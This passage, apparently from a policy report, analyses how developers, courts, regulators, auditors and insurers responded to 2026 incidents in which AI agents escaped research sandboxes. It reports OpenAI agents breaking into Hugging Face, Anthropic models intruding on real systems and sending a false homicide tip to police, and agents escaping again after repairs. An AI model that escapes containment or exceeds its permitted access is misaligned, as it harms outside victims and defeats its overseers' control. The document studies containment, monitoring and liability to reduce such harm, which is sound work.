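The evidence that public harm leads developers to improve containment comes mainly from July. OpenAI raised its standards for all research sandboxes after its agents had damaged another company, and Anthropic fixed its outside tests only after that attack became news. Anthropic's models had been breaking into real systems since January, but this harm changed nothing while nobody knew about it. A competitor's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review. In the race models described earlier, a rival matters mainly because it may get ahead, but here a rival's accident led a developer to become more careful. If this is common, requiring companies to report escapes could improve containment even at companies that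 haven't had one.

Pressure from regulators is an unlikely cause of the first responses, because officials had hardly any time to apply it. OpenAI began stopping its tests on the day of its security alert, and Anthropic stopped its tests on the day it began its review. Regulatory pressure is a more plausible cause of later decisions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the August changes came as the laboratories faced increased scrutiny. In September a departing Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", the Associated Press (2026) reported. Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases it published in October, some of which involved government websites.

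OpenAI and Anthropic have also asked for rules. OpenAI wrote that safety documentation should be required, and Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of pacing development together. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for this, unless it expected rules anyway and preferred ones it already met.

These explanations are hard to separate because their causes occurred almost at the same time. Between 16 and 23 July, Hugging Face reported the attack, OpenAI identified and disclosed its source, and Anthropic discovered problems of its own. Political attention followed within weeks. All three explanations predict stricter containment after that, and a company can have several motives at once. OpenAI and Anthropic are also not independent cases, because OpenAI's disclosure led to Anthropic's review.

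The public record is also selective. Anthropic described its April work in detail on 31 August, when it had a reason to show that it had been careful before the incidents. Outsiders would probably not hear about a developer that quietly fixed a dangerous sandbox, which would support the first explanation, or one that ignored a warning without consequences, which would count against it. Better evidence would show what several companies decided after internal warnings. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, may provide a little of this. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information, initially for eight weeks, but METR is mainly investigating how the models behaved.

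### Whether the restrictions will last

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their restrictions as temporary, but neither has published a precise test for lifting them. Engadget pointed out that OpenAI did not explain what the necessary improvements would look like. Anthropic names what must become reliable, but does not say how reliable it must be or who besides Anthropic would check.

A useful condition would need to specify both the monitors' success rate and the access that agents would have. Suppose that a laboratory ran a million tests, that one in a thousand led to an attempt to misuse internet access, and that monitors stopped 999 of every 1,000 attempts. The monitors would miss one attempt, and whether that is good enough depends on how much damage the agent could do with its access. Anthropic's new measures blocked every case in its October report, but a test on known cases can't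 establish how well they would work on unfamiliar ones.

There are good reasons not to fix a number in advance, since a later model may behave in ways that today's tests don't measure. But a vague condition, like the conditional safety commitments discussed earlier, is easier to declare satisfied when a competitor is catching up. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board can oversee them, but both are internal to the organization that wants to resume.

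OpenAI's earlier restarts give little reason for confidence in the October one. It repaired its systems in early July and resumed its hacking tests, but agents escaped again within days. It then spent the summer hardening its research environments, and another model escaped on 20 September. The October restart may turn out better because it followed much more demanding tests of the containment boundary, but OpenAI had also trusted its earlier repairs.

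Some changes will be easier to keep than others. OpenAI has already built its offline collection, and a default that blocks outgoing traffic needs little further justification once engineers have adapted their tools to it. Pressure to restore live access will probably come from evaluations, because developers want to know how an agent will behave on the websites customers use, and because their published scores depend on live tests.

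OpenAI and Anthropic could restore much of that access without formally ending either policy. OpenAI's exception for some evaluations could grow, and Anthropic's rules for outside testers already allow internet access when a test needs it and the parties can reliably detect and stop a model that oversteps its limits. Publishing evidence of better safeguards before widening such exceptions would support the view that the companies are responding to the risk. If they instead widen the exceptions without such evidence once news coverage fades, public harm and political pressure would seem better explanations for what they did in 2026.

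## Who pays for failures, and what law and audits require

Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI over the July attack. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, a Romanian article that draws on Politico's reporting. He asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources as compensation. If victims rarely sue, developers bear less of the harm from escapes and have less reason to pay for good sandboxes.

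### How liability changes the choice

Liability is a legal obligation to pay for harm. In the earlier illustration, each developer bore 25% of the harm and would have contained its agents if it had borne more than 35%. Outsiders bore the other 75%, so courts would only have to shift a little over 13% of the outsiders' losses onto the developer responsible. Fully compensating one victim in seven would be enough. The figures are invented, but the example shows that liability can lead developers to contain their agents even when most victims get no compensation.

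One in seven may still be optimistic. Victims can't sue over an intrusion they haven't noticed, and the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact in July had not noticed theirs. A developer also can't pay more than it owns. If an incident does $2 billion of harm and the developer has $100 million, it can pay for at most 5% of the harm. Lawsuits should therefore worry OpenAI and Anthropic more than they worry a small company with an equally dangerous agent.

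Under the law of negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and this caused the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for reasonable care, which compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm. In the illustration, containment costs the developer $8 million, the direct cost of $13 million minus the private benefit of $5 million. It avoids $40 million of expected harm, so a developer that did without it would be negligent. The developer would still be negligent if the court added the $6 million it loses to its rival, though the court arguably shouldn't add this, because the rival gains the same amount.

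Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Courts have traditionally applied this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Suppose an incident would cause 2,000 in harm, all of it to outsiders, and has a probability of 2.5% without containment and 0.5% with it. Under strict liability, a developer expects to pay 50 if it doesn't contain its agents and 10 if it does. Under negligence, it expects to pay 50 if it doesn't and nothing if it does. Negligence therefore rewards containment slightly more, provided courts can tell a good sandbox from a bad one.

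That is hard to do for training and internal tests, because the developer holds the evidence. Strict liability avoids this problem. It also gives the developer a reason to look for improvements that no court would think to require, since the developer still expects to pay the remaining 10. But, like the mistaken penalties discussed earlier, strict liability can give careful developers a reason to hide escapes.

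Product liability makes sellers pay for harm from defective products. It applies more naturally to agents in customers' hands than to training, where the developer hasn't sold anything. Plaintiffs often try to show that a safer design was practical. If an agent did damage because its sandbox was off by default, its user could point out that Codex starts with its sandbox on. One developer's strict default might therefore raise the legal standard for the others. However, courts first have to accept that an AI model is a product. Product liability also covers injuries and property damage more readily than purely financial losses, and a hacked company's losses are mostly financial.

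### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

The first lawsuit over the attack relies on computer-misuse law. Lotz (2026) reported it on 29 September in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The plaintiff, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, accuses OpenAI of breaking a California law against knowingly accessing a computer system without permission, or causing such access, according to *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Bot Mutiny is a little-known outlet, but its article quotes the complaint.

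LASST also cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, which stops a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Barring that defence doesn't prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that the company knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. OpenAI had a warning in late May, but a court might decide that knowing an agent had reached the internet is different from knowing that hundreds of agents would attack a particular company. Negligence seems to fit these facts better, because it requires only that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger.

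LASST acknowledges that no AI system attacked it. It is suing under California's unfair competition law and claims it was harmed by having to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the attack, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". A court might reject LASST as a plaintiff even if it thought OpenAI had broken the law.

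LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI's agents from accessing other people's systems without permission and requiring the company to change its development practices. The order would not compensate Hugging Face, but it would give OpenAI something close to a legal duty to contain its agents, including during tests.

California earlier considered a broader liability law, SB 1047. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, call it modest because it covered only mass casualties or damage above $500 million. If Delangue's $100 million is a fair measure of the harm to Hugging Face, the July attack would have fallen far below that threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and Stein and Harris complain that the expert report he then commissioned contained no substantive discussion of liability. Section 1714.46 creates no new liability,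 but it also applies to smaller harms.

Developers seem to be thinking about lawsuits. Anthropic warned in documents for its planned stock-market listing that agents create significant legal risks that are hard to foresee, according to Mediafax's *SUA deschid o investigație majoră asupra OpenAI și Anthropic*. The warning is weak evidence, because companies preparing to sell shares routinely warn investors about many kinds of risk.

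### The American government's response

On the day LASST sued, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* lists the companies as Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary of the one-page document, describes four layers of control:

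1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

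The first layer is the one that could lead to containment, and it covers training as well as products. But it lets the company choose the method, and the company might rely mostly on monitoring. The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

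The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could eventually include one for sandboxes. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. An agreement on how to isolate a test should be easier to defend than one on how fast to develop models, because it doesn't have to reduce what any company sells.

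The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic for possible unfair or deceptive practices. *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, reports that the agency took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the July attack. The FTC subpoenaed both companies on 14 October, a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, and some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

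If a company advertises a sandbox that doesn't work as claimed, the FTC might treat the advertising as deceptive, which would make such claims more reliable. Enforcement against deception works less well for sandboxes used in training, because a developer that never describes its training sandbox can't have misled anyone about it. The risk of enforcement may even encourage developers to publish less. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law.

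FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has argued that when a tool does what a person told it to do, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. That argument doesn't settle the July case, because nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. But Mediafax, citing Reuters, reports that Ferguson had also warned developers they could be responsible for attacks their agents carry out during security tests.

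On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Six days later the task force told AI companies to report runaway agents to federal authorities immediately or face the consequences, the Turkish news service TRT Haber reported. The warning came shortly after Anthropic disclosed the false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. TRT Haber says reporting is now mandatory but gives no legal basis, and a week later the task force was still considering whether to require it.

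MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* quotes Clayton telling developers whose products hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible". As law, this would be close to strict liability, but he said it in a television interview, which doesn't change what a plaintiff has to prove. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, pointed to existing product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Legal experts have warned that relying on existing laws will be difficult because product-liability and anti-hacking laws weren't written with AI models in mind, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*.

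At its first meeting, on 29 October, the task force agreed to develop ways for laboratories to warn the government of breaches and other problems. It didn't discuss new laws, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that the department's task force will develop guidance on prosecutions and on evaluating companies' compliance measures. If prosecutors began asking whether companies had tested their sandboxes, companies would have a reason to run the tests and keep the results. But the department's memorandum puts at least as much emphasis on misuse by foreign governments and criminals.

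On 12 November, the White House task force shifted from threats to reassurance, though accounts differ on whom it wanted to reassure. An unnamed official quoted by Bloomberg, as relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, said the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, perhaps longer, so that AI companies would report them. Marchive (2026), in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix*, also interpreted the measure as leniency towards AI companies whose models carry out attacks.

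Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies that suffer such attacks. He quotes a passage about organisations whose protections had been reasonable until recently, which clearly refers to victims. A Reuters report carried by CNA also describes options for letting providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, report attacks without fear of legal consequences, and it treats reporting standards for AI developers as separate work. The relief was therefore probably meant mainly for victims, though a loosely worded limit on liability could protect developers too.

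### Disclosure and the incentive to contain

If regulators promise not to punish a bank that an AI agent has attacked, the agent's developer remains just as liable. The developer may even be easier to sue, because the bank is more willing to report what happened. But the bank also has less reason to maintain its own defences. Limiting the developer's liability, by contrast, directly reduces its incentive to contain its systems, because it pays for a smaller share of the harm they cause.

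Suppose a developer has to pay $100 million if it reports an escape, and $200 million if it hides the escape and is found out. If the probability of discovery is 30%, hiding costs $60 million on average, so a selfish developer hides it. A liability limit that reduced the cost of reporting to $40 million would lead the developer to report instead. But each escape would then cost it $40 million instead of $60 million, so preventing one would be worth a third less.

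Regulators could instead double the penalty for hiding an escape to $400 million. Hiding would then cost $120 million on average, so the developer would report the escape and pay $100 million. This improves disclosure and strengthens the incentive to contain, but it works only if discovery is reasonably likely. If the chance of discovery were 10%, hiding would cost only $40 million on average, and the developer would stay quiet unless reporting also became cheaper. Reuters notes that companies often disclosed escapes weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

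Reports can also improve containment at other companies, as OpenAI's did at Anthropic, so a limit that weakened one developer's incentive might still make the industry safer overall. Nobody has measured either effect, so it isn't clear which would be larger.

A narrower protection would shield a company from liability for reporting a failure, but not for the failure itself. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies that share information about digital threats. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that banks, utilities and other industries want its liability protections to continue through 2035. A temporary measure keeps them in force until 11 December 2026. The privacy group EPIC opposes broader protection. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State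 Enforcement*, it criticizes senators for proposing to limit major technology companies' liability, and the states' power to act against them, just as AI makes data less secure.

A government could also limit a developer's liability for an escape only if the developer had tested its containment boundary beforehand and reported the escape promptly. This would reward both containment and disclosure, though someone would have to judge whether the tests were good enough.

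### Duties to contain, publish, report and be audited

A duty to contain would specify what a system must not be able to reach, or at least require the developer to limit what the system can reach. Most recent state laws work differently. Crowell & Moring describe a wave of them that require transparency plans, critical incident reports and, in Illinois (SB 315), safety audits.

California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents. The framework must cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models as well as from released products. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

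A developer can satisfy a duty to publish by accurately describing a weak sandbox. But if the developer promises strong isolation in a framework that the law requires it to follow, failing to provide that isolation breaks the law. The promise then works much like a duty to contain, except that the developer wrote the terms and can protect itself by keeping them vague.

A duty to report applies only after something has gone wrong. Reports help other developers learn and help victims find out whom to sue, but a company can fully comply while its agents keep escaping. An audit can come earlier, but its value depends on what the auditor checks. An auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own policy may approve a weak policy. In October 2026, California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. This should help keep out incompetent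 auditors, but someone still has to define what counts as a good sandbox.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring containment. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, including risk from developing the model. They must also report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A developer whose training runs could damage other companies' systems might have to isolate those runs to comply, but the article doesn't specify how developers must reduce risk.

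The US Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring say includes many of the accord's principles, such as internal risk management and independent evaluation. The accord says only that turning its commitments into law may make sense "over time".

### How an outsider can judge a sandbox

An insurer could charge developers less if they contain their agents. With the earlier figures, expected claims are $10 million for a contained agent and $50 million for an uncontained one. If the insurer can tell them apart, containment saves the developer about $40 million in premiums. If it can't, and insures equal numbers of each, it has to charge everyone about $30 million. Containment then saves the developer nothing, because the insurer pays the damages either way. Careful developers may also cancel their policies, leaving the insurer with the riskiest customers.

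Some insurers have tried to avoid insuring AI. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, said the technology seemed too much of a "black box". Riedenstein is mostly concerned with false statements, and her main example is a solar-panel company that sued Google for $110 million over an AI-generated search summary. The insurers' reluctance therefore isn't direct evidence of how they would treat an escaped agent.

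She also describes an argument from techUK, a British trade association, that safer systems should get lower premiums. That would require a way to measure safety. If insurers withdraw instead, companies will have to pay for accidents themselves. This would give rich companies more reason to be careful, but people harmed by a company that can't pay might get nothing.

Buyers and auditors need a way to measure containment as well. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, which appeared in March 2026, is an attempt to provide one. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* explains how it works. The taxonomy grades each of the seven layers described earlier, from isolating the processor to monitoring, and gives each a strength from 0 to 4:

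| Strength | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | The contained program has to cooperate |
| 2 | Software that the program can't get around from inside, but an operator can reconfigure |
| 3 | The operating system's kernel, with no way to undo the limit afterwards |
| 4 | The resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox |

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely the user can adjust each layer. The taxonomy also sets minimum scores for particular threats. To address data theft, for instance, a sandbox needs at least 2 each for files, network and credentials. A sandbox that scores 3, 3 and 1 fails, however good its other layers are. If the user adds a separate program that holds the keys outside the sandbox, the credentials score rises to 4 and the combination passes.

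When products work together, the taxonomy takes the highest score at each layer. That score is valid only if all the agent's actions go through both products. Claude Code's built-in tools for editing files run outside the sandbox it uses for commands, so a high score for the sandbox would not apply to the whole agent.

The project has graded 26 products, mostly by reading their documentation. It identifies the unverified scores and provides a program that users can run to check a real sandbox. The TechRadar article points out that the taxonomy doesn't cover what happens after a boundary fails, such as shutting the agent down or replacing stolen credentials. The taxonomy also doesn't measure how quickly an alert reaches a person. In July, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity eight days after its agents began breaking into Hugging Face. A sandbox with good logs could still have scored well despite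 that delay.

The chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, wrote the article. He argues that the real problem is poor sandboxes rather than models that can escape, and his company would probably benefit if buyers demanded better sandboxes. Still, his attempt to grade OpenAI's July sandbox is informative because he mostly could not do it. The company's public statements left out several of the layers, so outsiders may be unable to judge the sandboxes they have most reason to worry about.

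Other standards don't fill this gap. TechRadar describes the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST as guidance on how organisations manage risk, with no grades for sandboxes. RAND has defined five security levels, but they are for protecting models from theft.

Even a reliable grade for a product would not have prevented the incidents in Anthropic's outside tests, where a misunderstanding left the internet connection open. An auditor has to test the sandbox as the developer has set it up, and test it again when the set-up changes. An annual audit would soon be out of date in a laboratory where thousands of researchers keep changing their environments. Auditors may also hesitate to criticize the company that pays them. Kupor suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government could still check compliance itself, which would help if the government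 had enough experts.

### What reaches training and internal tests

The available measures reach products much more easily than they reach training and internal testing, where the most serious escapes of 2026 happened.

| Measure | Training and internal tests | Released agents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes, if victims notice the harm and can prove carelessness | Yes, though the user may share the blame |
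| Product liability | Probably not | Yes, if courts treat the agent as a product |
| Computer-misuse law | Yes, but proving knowledge may be hard | Yes, though the user may be the one responsible |
| White House accord | Yes, voluntarily | Yes, voluntarily |
| FTC's consumer-protection powers | Mainly when a company has made public claims | Yes |
| SB 53 | Partly, through the published framework | Yes |
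| EU's AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, where risks come from development | Yes |
| Sandbox grades | Only if the developer gives outsiders access | Yes |

Insurance isn't in the table because it depends on the other measures. An insurer has little reason to inspect a training sandbox unless the developer is likely to have to pay for an escape.

Liability is the most promising of these for training, because it applies wherever the harm started and doesn't require the government to know how a sandbox should work. Its main weakness is that victims may never find out what happened or who was responsible. A duty to report escapes would help, as long as it doesn't come with a general exemption from liability for them.

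But lawsuits and reports can't stop the first escape, and the damage from a very capable model might exceed what any developer could pay. An auditor who tests the boundary before a training run starts could prevent some of that damage. The accord already calls for independent auditors and covers training, so the companies could have auditors do these tests without waiting for Congress. For now, no court would enforce the accord against companies that declined to do so or ignored the results.
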